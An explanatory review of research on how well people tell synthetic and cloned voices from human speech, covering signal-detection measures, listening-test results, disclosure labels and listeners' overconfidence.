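# How well people detect synthetic voices, and whether disclosure changes their trust

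## Synthetic voices, and how detection and trust are measured

A synthetic voice is speech that a computer model produces. Engineers have been building talking machines for more than fifty years, but for most of that time few people could have mistaken one for a person. Neural networks changed this in about a decade. Synthetic voices now narrate audiobooks and advertisements, answer customer-service calls, read web pages aloud to blind users and restore speech to people who have lost their own. Criminals also use them. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes how fraudsters in 2019 imitated the chief executive of a UK energy company's parent firm and obtained a transfer of $243,000. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in an imitation of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire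 primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that a magician made the recording for $150, using a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month.

Psychologists, speech engineers and management researchers have studied whether people who answer the phone can tell that a voice is synthetic, and whether they act differently if told. Their methods often differ so much that comparing their numbers takes some care.

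### How text becomes speech

Most text-to-speech systems work in stages. Software first converts the written words into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language, so that "though" and "tough" sound different despite their similar spelling. An acoustic model then uses the phonemes to predict the audio, typically as a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. This stage sets the timing, pitch and emphasis. Last, a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play. Some newer systems merge these stages or generate the waveform directly.

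Early speech synthesis systems cut up recordings of a speaker and joined the pieces, and listeners could hear the joins. The statistical models that followed removed the joins, but they predicted averaged sounds, which made the voice flat. In 2016, Google's WaveNet used a neural network to generate the waveform itself and captured much of the small variation in inflection that had been lost in averaging. Since then, the main change has been scale. One recent system, OmniVoice, was trained on 581,000 hours of recordings and speaks more than 600 languages, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026).

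### Voice clones and generic voices

A voice clone copies the voice of a particular real person. Making one used to require recording that person at length and building a new database or retraining a model. Current systems don't require this. In one common design, a separate network called the speaker encoder compresses a sample of the target's speech into a list of numbers that captures what is distinctive about the voice. The acoustic model takes those numbers as input alongside the text. Engineers train such encoders on speaker verification, the task of checking whether two recordings come from the same person, so the numbers reflect identity more than words. Another design, VALL-E, splits audio into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, much as a language model does with text, and continues from the sample in the same voice.

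Modern systems can clone a voice from a sample of 3 to 10 seconds, according to *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR*. Sun and colleagues note that background noise in the sample can carry over into the clone, and that accents scarce in the training data come out less well. A related technique, voice conversion, starts from speech instead of text. One person says the words, and the software re-renders them in someone else's voice.

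A generic synthetic voice doesn't copy a particular person. *CtrlSpeech* (2026) distinguishes systems that work from a reference recording, as cloning does, from systems that follow a written description. ElevenLabs, whose tools appear in much of this research, offers both. *Can conceptual beliefs shape impressions from voices?* describes ElevenLabs' Voice Design feature, which builds a voice from a prompt. The company's example prompt describes a friendly Zeus with a huge, deep voice.

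Results for voice clones do not carry over to generic synthetic voices. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, made both kinds for the same set of 40 human speakers. They made the clones by giving ElevenLabs about four minutes of speech from each speaker, and the generic voices by choosing only gender, age and accent. Listeners judged the clones to be human much more often than the generic voices. An average across both kinds would depend mostly on the proportion of each.

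Whether a cloned voice sounds human is also a separate question from whether it sounds like the original speaker. Barrington and colleagues tested the two with separate groups. One group heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both, while the other heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. The listeners didn't know the speakers, so a good clone would sound to them like any unfamiliar person, whereas a parent who hears a child's voice on the phone already knows how that child sounds.

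### The listening test

In the usual experiment, people hear recordings one at a time, half of them human and half synthetic, and give one of two answers for each. Because the split is even, guessing scores 50% on average. Barrington and colleagues gave 300 listeners two labelled examples of each kind, then played them 40 clips each without telling them that the split was even. They also included four attention checks, clips that told listeners which answer to choose, and excluded anyone who failed one. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, used 20 human and 20 cloned voices, and arranged them so that nobody heard both a speaker and that speaker's clone.

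The choice of clips matters as much as the choice of listeners. Lavan and colleagues regenerated any synthetic clip with an obvious glitch, reasoning that a deceiver would discard bad takes too. To keep the comparison fair, they also removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from the human recordings. This is defensible, but it removes cues that listeners might have used on a real call. Ivory and colleagues reused the same recordings, so the two studies do not have independent samples of voices.

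Researchers often sum up such a test as the percentage of right answers, which doesn't distinguish between taking a synthetic voice for a person and taking a person for a machine. The first mistake may cost someone their savings, and the second may lead them to hang up on their bank or a relative in trouble. If half the clips are synthetic, someone who answers "human" every time scores 50% by getting every human clip right and every synthetic clip wrong.

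### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates these using two rates. The *hit rate*, H, is the share of human clips that the listener calls human, and the *false alarm rate*, F, is the share of synthetic clips that the listener calls human.

The theory supposes that every clip gives the listener some impression of humanness, stronger or weaker. Impressions vary, so the human clips form one bell curve along that scale and the synthetic clips form another, usually lower down and overlapping the first. The listener sets a cut-off and calls everything above it human. H is then the part of the human curve above the cut-off, and F the part of the synthetic curve above it. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas that recover the hidden picture from the two rates:

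d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve that has that proportion of the curve's area to its left. The curve peaks at 0, and positions on it are measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. Half the area lies left of the peak, so z(0.5) = 0. Eighty per cent lies left of 0.84, so z(0.8) = 0.84, and by symmetry z(0.2) = −0.84.

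Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. At 0 the curves coincide and the listener cannot tell the voices apart. Response bias, c, is the distance from the cut-off to the point midway between the peaks. A negative c means the listener leans towards answering "human", and a positive c towards "synthetic".

Take two listeners who each hear 100 human and 100 synthetic clips.

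| | Listener X | Listener Y |
|---|---|---|
| Human clips called human | 80 | 60 |
| Synthetic clips called human | 40 | 20 |
| Accuracy on human clips | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy on synthetic clips | 60% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | −0.25 | −0.84 |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| c | −0.29 | +0.29 |

X and Y are equally good at telling synthetic voices from real ones, but X is more inclined to judge a voice real, so a fraudster using a synthetic voice would fool X twice as often as Y.

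Overall accuracy correctly ranks these two listeners as equals, but this isn't always so. Suppose a third listener calls 94 of the human clips and 67 of the synthetic clips human. Overall accuracy falls to 63.5%, even though this listener tells the voices apart about as well as the others. Their d′ is still about 1.1, and only their bias has changed, to about −1. A d′ of 1.1 corresponds to picking out the human voice about 78% of the time when given one clip of each kind.

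These measures have limitations. d′ is free of bias only if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that checking this takes graded ratings, not a test with two answers. Perfect scores also cause a problem, because a listener who gets all 20 human clips right has H = 1, and z(1) is infinite. A common correction adds half a hit and one trial, which gives 20.5 out of 21, or a z of 1.98. Finally, the sign of c depends on which voice the researcher counts as the target. Lavan's and Ivory's teams both count the human voice, as in the formulas above. Counting the synthetic voice instead would reverse the sign of c without changing d′.

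### What the standard test leaves out

Fewer than half the voices on real phone calls are synthetic, at least for now. If 10 of 1,000 callers were synthetic, X would catch 6 of them and wrongly suspect 198 humans, so about 97% of X's suspicions would be mistaken. X's skill is the same as in the laboratory, but a verdict of "synthetic" is much less likely to be correct. That skill may not depend much on the share of fakes. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) varied the share of fabricated speeches and found no statistically significant effect on how well people told them from real ones. However, the kind of synthetic voice in the mix did affect how Lavan's listeners judged human recordings. They called the same recordings human 81% of the time among generic synthetic voices, but 62% among clones.

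A bigger difference is that people in a listening test know they are listening for fakes. Ivory and colleagues cite truth-default theory, which holds that people take what they hear as authentic until something makes them suspicious. Test instructions give listeners a reason for suspicion that phone calls usually don't. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, argue that laboratory tests therefore systematically overestimate human detection. They also criticize the two-answer format because it cannot show which part of a recording a listener finds suspicious. Their 47 participants instead marked suspect passages in clips that were human, synthetic or spliced from both, and the researchers scored the marks in windows of a fifth of a second. This method suits edited recordings, but its accuracy figures are not directly comparable with those from the usual test.

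### What researchers mean by trust

Trust has no equivalent of d′, and researchers use the word for at least three things.

Some studies collect ratings of the voice. Lavan and colleagues asked listeners to rate how trustworthy each voice sounded from 0 to 100, before revealing that any of the voices were synthetic. These ratings measure a first impression based on a sentence about rainbows. They don't measure whether listeners would believe the speaker about money.

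Belief in the message is a separate measure. Researchers ask whether a news item, advertisement or podcast seems credible, or whether the listener feels a need to check it. A listener can find a voice cold and still believe what it says, as most people do with a satnav.

Studies also measure behavior, such as whether people stay on the line, buy the product or hand over money. *Digital Lyrebirds* reports experiments that measure trust by a participant's willingness to play an investment game with an AI partner that speaks aloud. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) had a voice bot call 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform and recorded, among other things, whether the drivers responded.

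People's stated trust in a system often differs from how they behave towards it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* reviews earlier experiments in which people's stated trust in an automated aid did not match how much they used it. Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of trust. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that the same decision to rely on a system can come from high trust in one person and low trust in another. A driver may take a load from a bot he distrusts because he needs the work, or hang up on a bot he believes because he dislikes talking to machines. Questionnaires often blend an attitude ("I trust it") with an intention ("I would use it"), but they are still the main measure in the wider field. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* reviewed 33 studies, of which 24 relied mainly on participants' self-reports.

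### Disclosure and machine-readable marks

Disclosure means telling listeners that a voice is synthetic, through a spoken notice at the start of a call, a written label beside a recording, or an announcement. To measure its effect, researchers play the same audio to everyone and tell only some of them, so that differences in how voices sound aren't confused with what people think of AI. The drop in ratings, belief or cooperation among those who are told is called the disclosure penalty.

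Machine-readable marks are meant for software. One kind, the watermark, is a pattern in the sound that is too faint to notice but that a detector can find. Another, the provenance record, is data about the file's origin that is attached to the file. Sun and colleagues list watermarking and provenance tracking among the safeguards under development for voice cloning. The European Union covers marking and labelling in a single code of practice under its AI Act, but the two reach people differently. A hidden mark changes nothing for a listener until a phone, platform or app detects it and displays a warning, which then serves as the disclosure. A provenance record doesn't help someone who hears the clip over the phone.

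Labels can also vouch for a recording. Erscoi and Kinnunen showed some participants a written label saying that the audio had a trusted origin, regardless of what the clip contained. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of reassurance and cannot be used to estimate the disclosure penalty.

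## Listening tests: how often people tell synthetic speech from human speech

In the large tests up to 2023, listeners correctly told synthetic speech from human speech a little more than 70% of the time. They did worse against the commercial voice clones of 2024, and in two studies they did barely better than chance. Accuracy has therefore fallen, but it is harder to say by how much, because scores vary by 10 or 20 percentage points with the choice of voices and clips, and some of the best-known comparisons use results from different kinds of tests.

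### The early tests

*Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) used an online game as its listening test. Players heard a clip, answered "fake" or "authentic", and then saw the right answer beside the guess of a detection program. They could play as many rounds as they liked, and the analysis covers 14,912 judgements from the 472 people who finished at least ten. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) puts the players' overall accuracy at 72.8%, with almost no difference between human clips (72.7%) and synthetic ones (72.9%). Barrington and colleagues quote 80% for the same game. That matches the later accuracy of people who played 20 rounds or more, who started at 67% and improved with feedback over the first ten rounds before levelling off.

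The synthetic clips came from 13 systems in ASVspoof 2019, a collection that engineers use to test whether software can protect voice logins. Players detected one system more than 99% of the time, but two others, built on the neural networks Tacotron 2 and WaveNet, only 50% to 60% of the time. The researchers weighted each system by how often players had missed it, so a system with a 55% detection rate came up about twelve times as often as one with a 99% rate. Players therefore heard fewer obvious fakes, and the 72.9% figure reflects the mix of clips they heard, which changed as their scores did, rather than a simple average over the 13 systems.

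The other much-quoted early figure, 73%, comes from *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023). About half of the study's 529 participants heard clips one at a time, and this group correctly identified 73% of the synthetic clips and 67.8% of the human ones. Their overall accuracy was 70.4%, with a d′ of about 1.07. Mai's team suspected that the briefing had made people wary by telling them to expect fakes.

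The other half heard each sentence twice, once from a human speaker and once from the machine, and correctly picked out the machine 85.6% of the time. Choosing between two clips is easier than judging one, but listeners with a d′ of 1.07 on single clips would be expected to get only about 78% of such pairs right. Hearing the same words side by side therefore seems to have helped listeners notice flaws they missed in a single clip. People answering a phone can't make this comparison, and Mai and colleagues point out that even someone who knows the speaker is unlikely to have a recording of that speaker saying the same sentence.

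Their test also used only two voices, one woman speaking English and another speaking Mandarin, reading generic sentences of 2 to 11 seconds. The synthetic speech came from one openly available system, VITS, which its developers had trained on recordings of the same two women. Mai and colleagues called VITS an older approach even then, and expected speech from newer systems to be harder to detect.

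Diel and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 studies of synthetic media, with 86,155 participants in total. Average accuracy was 55.5% across all media and 62% for audio, the highest of any medium. A pooled figure like this goes out of date quickly because it averages over the synthesis systems the original studies used. The paper also came out before the main tests of commercial voice clones.

### Commercial voice clones

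Barrington and colleagues objected that none of the earlier tests had used a current commercial system. They started from recordings of 220 Americans, each responding to 32 prompts, some by reading a script and some by talking freely. They gave ElevenLabs the first two recordings from each speaker and had the resulting clone repeat what the speaker had said in the others. Their 300 listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the human clips and 60.8% of the clones, which gives a d′ of about 0.7, compared with 1.2 in the 2021 game. Listeners varied widely, with a fifth doing no better than chance on the clones and a tenth no better than chance on the human clips.

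Listeners did worse in Lavan and colleagues' experiments. In one, 50 people heard the 40 human voices and their clones. They called the clones human 58% of the time and the real people 62%. The average d′ was 0.10, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Another 50 people heard the same human clips mixed with generic synthetic voices. They called 41% of the generic voices human and 81% of the real ones, for a d′ of 1.30.

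People judge some AI-generated faces to be human more often than they do photographs of real people, an effect known as hyperrealism. Lavan's team looked for the same effect in voices and expected clones to be the most likely to show it. On average, clones did not, but listeners rated some speakers' clones as more real than the speakers themselves.

A second experiment played all 120 voices to a new group of 50 listeners, who called 72% of the human voices human, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices. For the generic voices, Lavan and colleagues report a d′ of 2.93 and a bias of +0.51, but that d′ is wrong, or at least inconsistent with these rates. A listener with those scores would call about 83% of human voices human and about 2% of generic ones. The reported rates give a d′ of about 0.9 and a slight bias in the opposite direction. The researchers averaged d′ over individual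 listeners, which can raise it above the value from pooled rates (1.30 against 1.1 for the generic voices in the first round), but can't plausibly triple it, so 0.9 is the better estimate.

Ivory and colleagues played Lavan's human clips and clones to 172 people aged 18 to 30, who could not replay them. The listeners were right 53.95% of the time (d′ = 0.20). They judged about 56% of the human voices and about 49% of the clones to be human. These percentages are calculated from the paper's figures of 28% and 24%, which are shares of all trials, half with human voices and half with clones.

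The same people also judged faces, half of them photographs and half images from Adobe's Firefly generator. They did much better than with voices, getting 65.5% right with a d′ of 0.85. In Diel's meta-analysis, by contrast, audio was the easiest medium. The difference probably has more to do with the particular faces and voices used than with how well people judge by sight or hearing.

Ivory's main question was whether some people have a general ability to detect synthetic media. If so, those who did well on faces should also have done well on voices, but scores on one task accounted for only 2% of the variation in the other. The researchers take this as initial evidence against a general ability, but it is weak evidence. With 20 clips of each kind, luck alone would give the d′ scores of listeners with no ability a standard deviation of about 0.4, and the actual standard deviation for voices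 was 0.45. Scores that depend mostly on luck would correlate weakly even if a general ability existed.

Most of this research uses English, but San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025) tested 28 native speakers of Spanish and 26 of Japanese in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*. Each listener judged clips in both languages. The set of 80 clips drew on audiobooks and celebrity interviews, and half were generated with ElevenLabs. Accuracy averaged 59.11%. Like Barrington's listeners, they judged human clips more accurately than synthetic ones, and they were more accurate in their own language.

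### The 2026 game, and whether people now distrust real speech

Müller and Choong reopened the online game with the same interface and the same method of favouring systems that are hard to detect, but increased the number of synthetic speech systems from 13 to 138. The 1,768 people who played at least five rounds made 35,532 judgements, making this the largest listening test of synthetic speech so far.

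Players had the most trouble with commercial services such as ElevenLabs and Resemble AI, the systems that the public can most easily use. They caught 61.3% of clips from these services, compared with 65.9% from systems that, like VALL-E, generate speech token by token, and 75.4% from an older family that includes Tacotron 2. Newer systems weren't always more convincing, since players caught 76.8% of clips from flow-matching systems, a newer design that gradually turns random noise into speech. Players did best on a batch of clips from the ASVspoof 5 collection, catching 85.9%. A detection program tested on the same clips as the players was right 94.5% of the time.

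Compared with 2021, accuracy on synthetic clips barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on human clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech about as well as before, but have grown suspicious of recordings in general. They call this a "skepticism shift" and argue that the greater danger from synthetic voices may be the loss of trust in genuine ones. If they are right, the consequences for journalism and the courts would be serious, so the claim deserves scrutiny.

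Calculated from the two pairs of rates, players' sensitivity (d′) fell from 1.21 in 2021 to 0.92 in 2026, while their response bias went from 0 to +0.10, a slight lean towards "synthetic". They had become worse at telling the voices apart, even though the share of synthetic clips they caught held steady. If players had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more synthetic clips. At the 2021 sensitivity, players who mistook 36% of human clips for synthetic would have caught about 80% of the synthetic ones, but players in 2026 caught 71%.

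The signal-detection model can roughly separate the effects of poorer discrimination and added suspicion. With a d′ of 0.92 and no bias toward either answer, players would have scored about 67.7% on both kinds of clip. This suggests that about five of the 8.6 points lost on human clips came from poorer discrimination and between three and four from added suspicion, which also brought accuracy on synthetic clips back up to 71.2%. The exact numbers aren't very reliable, because the split depends on the usual assumption of two equally wide bell curves and on rates pooled over many different players. But some mixture of the two effects fits the results better than suspicion alone.

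The two games also used different recordings of human speech. The 2021 clips came from ASVspoof 2019, while the 2026 clips came from LJSpeech, in which one woman reads from non-fiction books; In-The-Wild, a set of recordings collected online; and ASVspoof 5. Nobody knows how the 2021 players would have scored on the 2026 clips, but Mai's experiment gives a hint, because its English human clips also came from LJSpeech. About three years before the second game, its listeners recognized only 67.8% of human clips (English and Mandarin together), already most of the way down to the second game's 64.1%.

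The quality of the fakes also affects how people judge real voices. Lavan's two groups of listeners scored 81% and 62% on the same human recordings. Both groups took part on 8 October 2024, so a change in public attitudes can't explain the 19-point gap. The group that scored 62% heard better fakes, and people who keep hearing near-perfect clones start to doubt every voice. The fakes in the 2026 game were much better overall than those of 2021, so players would probably have rejected more human clips even if their trust in recordings outside the game had not changed.

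Players in the 2026 game also had less practice than those in the 2021 game. The researchers kept 2021 players who had finished at least ten rounds, but required only five in 2026. The average player completed about 32 rounds in 2021 and about 20 in 2026. Since feedback raised accuracy in both games, the later players had less chance to improve.

A last difficulty is that the reported accuracies don't fit the described design. Müller and Choong write that the game drew a human clip half the time. Accuracies of 64.1% on human clips and 71.2% on synthetic ones would then average about 67.7%, but they report 68.7%, which requires that roughly 65% of the judgements concerned synthetic clips. Their breakdown by type of system points to about the same share. If players heard nearly two synthetic clips for every human one, and were given the right answer after each, they would reasonably have learned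 to answer "fake" more often. This worry goes away if human clips were instead dropped later, when the researchers filtered the data. The paper doesn't make clear which happened.

This comparison can't show whether trust in recordings has held up. The other recent tests give little sign of a general lean towards suspicion, since Barrington's, Lavan's and Ivory's listeners all leaned slightly towards "human" when they judged clones. However, once people know that there are good clones about, they consistently reject a large share of genuine voices, between 28% and 44%. Müller's team could test whether that rate has risen since 2021 by playing the 2021 clips, human and synthetic, to new players.

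### Why the results differ

The table lists the tests with separate rates for human and synthetic clips. The d′ and c values are calculated from the pooled rates, so they differ slightly from published values that average over listeners.

| Test | Synthetic speech | Human clips right | Synthetic clips right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 13 systems, up to 2019 | 72.7% | 72.9% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
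| Mai and colleagues | VITS, two speakers | 67.8% | 73.0% | 1.07 | +0.08 |
| Barrington and colleagues | ElevenLabs clones | 67.4% | 60.8% | 0.73 | −0.09 |
| Lavan and colleagues, first experiment | ElevenLabs generic voices | 81% | 59% | 1.11 | −0.33 |
| Lavan and colleagues, first experiment | ElevenLabs clones | 62% | 42% | 0.10 | −0.25 |
| Ivory and colleagues | The same clones | 56% | 51% | 0.20 | −0.06 |
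| Müller and Choong | 138 systems | 64.1% | 71.2% | 0.92 | +0.10 |

Accuracy varies even more across the wider literature. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 studies and reports average accuracies from 16% to 80%, with a large proportion between 60% and 80%. The 16% is hardly comparable with the other figures because it comes from an experiment in which some clips spliced human and synthetic speech together and listeners could also answer "partially fake".

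Gohsen and colleagues name the synthesis method as one of the most important factors in how well people detect synthetic speech. In a 2024 study by Warren and colleagues, it changed average accuracy by up to 20 points. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (Malinka, Firc and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect by comparing YourTTS, an open-source system from 2022, with a 2024 version of ElevenLabs. Both systems cloned the same nine public figures from about three minutes of speech each, and the same 82 listeners judged the results under the same procedure. Their scores are given as F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of synthetic sentences that listeners caught with the share of their suspicions that were right. The listeners scored 0.92 on YourTTS and 0.48 on ElevenLabs.

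Experts also detected ElevenLabs speech less often than YourTTS speech, but the drop was smaller than for other listeners. Only three people in the Czech Republic routinely compare voices for the police and courts, and two of them took Malinka's test. In English, they caught 94% of the YourTTS sentences and 65% of the ElevenLabs ones. In Czech, their working language, they caught 84% and 63%, so listening in a foreign language can't be the main reason for the drop.

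Those two examiners also made opposite kinds of mistake. On the Czech recordings, Examiner A correctly identified all 16 genuine sentences but only 4 of the 16 ElevenLabs clones. Examiner B identified all 16 clones but accepted only 5 of the 16 genuine sentences. Their overall accuracies were close, at 62.5% and 65.6%, as were their d′ values, at about 1.3 and 1.4 after the standard correction for perfect scores. Their biases were opposite, at about −1.3 and +1.2, so a court's view of the same recordings would have depended on which examiner it consulted. Neither examiner was confident in these mistakes, and Malinka and colleagues caution that two people can't represent a profession.

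Barrington's listeners did better on longer clips and on unscripted speech. To separate the two effects, the researchers played 25 further clips to 30 new people. Median accuracy was 56.7% for scripted clips, 76.7% for unscripted ones and 83.3% for clips in which the speaker read a question aloud and then answered it. But the unscripted clips still tended to be longer, and there were too few clips to separate the effects statistically. Mai's team found no significant effect of length among people who heard one clip at a time. Their clips were all read aloud and lasted no more than 11 seconds, so the two findings don't really conflict. Longer clips may have been easier to judge mainly because they tended to be unscripted.

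Barrington's and Lavan's teams both used ElevenLabs' instant cloning, but listeners told clones from humans better in Barrington's test (d′ of 0.73) than in Lavan's (0.10). Differences in the human clips probably account for much of the gap. Every listener correctly judged six of the recordings in Barrington's test. All six were human, five were unscripted, and they contained mouth clicks, background noise and plenty of "um". Lavan's team had removed such sounds from its recordings, and all its speakers read from the same short passage, in clips that averaged under three seconds. Lavan's team also made its clones from more speech, about four minutes compared with two spoken answers in Barrington's test. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is a guess.

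**Language.** Knowing a language helps people detect synthetic speech in it, though being a native speaker may add little for those who already understand it well. San Segundo's volunteers heard both their own language and one that many of them presumably did not speak, and the foreign one was harder. Mai found English and Mandarin equally hard, but each listener was fluent in the language of the test, so neither language seems to give its speakers an advantage. In Müller's 2021 game, the 367 of 472 players who were not native English speakers did slightly worse than the rest. By 2026 native speakers had no significant advantage.

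Results also depend on which fakes listeners hear alongside a recording, as Lavan's two groups showed, and on when the clips were made, which can be long before publication. Ivory's paper appeared in June 2026, but it used clones that Lavan's team made for experiments in October 2024. Malinka's paper, from November 2026, also used ElevenLabs clips from 2024. The low scores on commercial clones therefore describe systems that are now at least two years old, and newer ones may well be harder to detect.

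### From a half-and-half test to a telephone call

When 1 call in 100 is synthetic, about 97% of the calls that the imaginary listener X suspects are human. Out of 10,000 calls, a listener as accurate as the players in the 2026 game would suspect 71 of the 100 synthetic ones and about 3,554 of the 9,900 human ones, so about 98% of the suspected calls would be human.

| Share of calls that are synthetic | Share of suspicions that are correct |
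|---|---|
| 50% | 66% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% |

This listener suspects 71.2% of synthetic voices and 35.9% of human ones. A suspicion therefore roughly doubles the odds that the caller is a machine, whatever those odds were beforehand, but a small chance is still small after doubling. A verdict of "human" is no more decisive, since it cuts the odds by only a little more than half. Both verdicts provide some evidence, but what the listener already knew about the call should usually count for more.

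This calculation uses rates from a game in which about half the clips, or more, were synthetic and all the players knew it. Both rates would probably be different on the telephone.

The mix of human and AI voices in daily life would differ from the mix in a listening test. Lavan and colleagues suggest that studies of deception should use a share of AI voices close to what people normally hear.

People on a real call may also pay less attention to the voice, as Barrington's team warns. Gohsen and colleagues tested a mild version of this by cloning four well-known newsreaders and asking 30 people to judge whether clips were real or fake while doing a simple memory task. The extra task did not generally lower their accuracy. Accuracy rose when the researchers instead showed related news footage with the audio. These results are mildly reassuring about distraction, but the group was small, the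 memory task was easy, and the participants knew they were looking for fakes.

The largest difference between these tests and real phone calls is how readily people suspect a voice. On the phone, people don't doubt a third of all genuine callers. Suppose a person has the same sensitivity as the 2026 players, a d′ of 0.92, but wrongly doubts only 2 in every 100 human callers. By the same formulas, this person would catch about 13% of the synthetic voices and miss the rest. If 1 call in 100 were synthetic, about 6% of the person's suspicions would be correct, three times the share in the example above.

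## Confidence, cues and training: whether listeners know when they are right

Poor accuracy does less harm when listeners know they are guessing, because someone unsure whether a caller is human can hang up and ring back on a number they trust. Someone who is wrongly sure the caller is human has no reason to check. So it matters how closely listeners' confidence follows their accuracy, and whether training improves either.

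### Calibration and the confidence-accuracy gap

A listener is well calibrated if about 80% of the judgements they make with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence. The usual summary is the confidence-accuracy gap, which is average confidence minus average accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence.

The gap leaves out something important. Suppose two listeners each judge 20 clips, feeling 90% sure about ten and 60% sure about the other ten.

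| | Listener P | Listener Q |
|---|---|---|
| Right when 90% sure | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Right when 60% sure | 5 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Average confidence | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Gap | 15 points | 15 points |

Listeners P and Q are both overconfident by 15 points, but P's confidence is still useful because P is right more often when sure. Psychologists call this link between confidence and accuracy "resolution". Q is right 60% of the time whether sure or not, so Q's certainty doesn't help predict whether an answer is correct. P could learn to read "I'm certain" as "probably", but no such correction would help Q.

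### Overconfidence about video

*Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021), the original study of overconfidence about deepfakes, tested video rather than voices. Its 210 participants watched 16 clips of about ten seconds each, after being told that half were deepfakes, and judged them correctly 57.6% of the time. After each clip they rated their chance of being right from 50% (a coin flip) to 100%. These ratings averaged about 78%, roughly 20 points above their accuracy. Accuracy on individual clips ranged from 47% to 78%, but average confidence ranged only from 74% to 83%, so viewers seem to have hardly noticed which clips were hard.

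Some of that gap probably comes from the scale, which started at 50%. People who were only guessing could only misjudge their accuracy upwards, and anyone unsure would tend towards the middle, 75%. Köbis and colleagues also asked people at the end how many of the 16 clips they had judged correctly, and paid 50p for an estimate within one of the true number. People still overestimated, but the effect was small, about 0.18 of a standard deviation based on the reported test statistic.

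People with fewer right answers tended to be more overconfident (correlation −0.475). The researchers acknowledge that this is less striking than it sounds, because they calculated overconfidence as a person's estimated score minus their actual score. If everyone gave the same estimate, the lowest scorers would automatically be the most overconfident.

Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, found a smaller gap with videos that had sound, some of which had only the audio faked. Their 110 participants judged 40 videos from each of two collections, FakeAVCeleb and DFDC, learned the right answer after each one, and then judged the same videos again. Even after this feedback, they overrated themselves by about 12 points on FakeAVCeleb and 13 on DFDC when they rated their overall confidence at the end.

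### Overconfidence about voices

In a voice study by Erscoi and Kinnunen, 47 listeners marked suspect passages instead of giving one answer per clip. Their average confidence was 71.5%, but the crowd's combined verdicts were right on 12 of 20 clips, or 60%.

| Study | Material | How people gave their confidence | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | Video | After each clip, from 50% to 100% | 78% | 58% | 20 points |
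| Hashmi and colleagues | FakeAVCeleb videos | Once, at the end | 78% | 66% | 12 points |
| Hashmi and colleagues | DFDC videos | Once, at the end | 77% | 64% | 13 points |
| Erscoi and Kinnunen | Voice | After each clip, agreement on five points | 72% | 60% (crowd) | 12 points |

(The confidence figures for Hashmi's participants are worked out from the gaps and the average accuracy over both rounds.)

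Confidence is between 72% and 78% every time. People may feel about equally sure whatever they are judging, or they may tend to choose the same part of any scale. Erscoi and Kinnunen's listeners rated the statement "I am confident in my evaluation" on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". If the conversion to percentages was linear, "agree" equals 75%, so 71.5% means that the typical listener more or less agreed.

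The 60% accuracy figure is less reliable than the confidence figure it is compared with. It describes a crowd, whereas the confidence figure describes individuals, and it depends heavily on a scoring rule. Listeners heard five human clips, five fully synthetic ones and ten that spliced the two. A clip counted as human if it had no marks, as fully synthetic if marks covered more than 70% of its length, and as partly synthetic in between. Under this rule, the crowd correctly classified four of the five human clips, eight of the ten spliced ones and none of the five fully synthetic ones.

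But the crowd judged all five of those clips partly synthetic, not human. In an ordinary listening test, where listeners decide only whether a clip is human, those answers would have counted as five correct detections. The crowd would then have scored at least 17 out of 20, or 85%, well above the listeners' confidence. This doesn't show that people are underconfident, since a crowd usually does better than its individual members, but it makes the 12-point gap weak evidence of overconfidence.

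### What the marked passages show

In the same experiment, listeners marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech and 3.6% of the speech in the human clips. They were therefore more than twice as likely to mark synthetic speech as human speech, which gives a d′ of about 0.4, a weak ability but above chance. Erscoi and Kinnunen describe the 8.3% as below chance, but chance would be 50% only for people who marked half of everything they heard, and these listeners marked far less.

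The 8.3% also understates how suspicious people were. Listeners could mark a stretch of the clip or flag a single moment, and the scoring counted each flag as about 0.4 seconds, a fifth of a second on either side. Someone who suspected a whole ten-second clip but flagged only two moments in it would get credit for detecting 8% of it.

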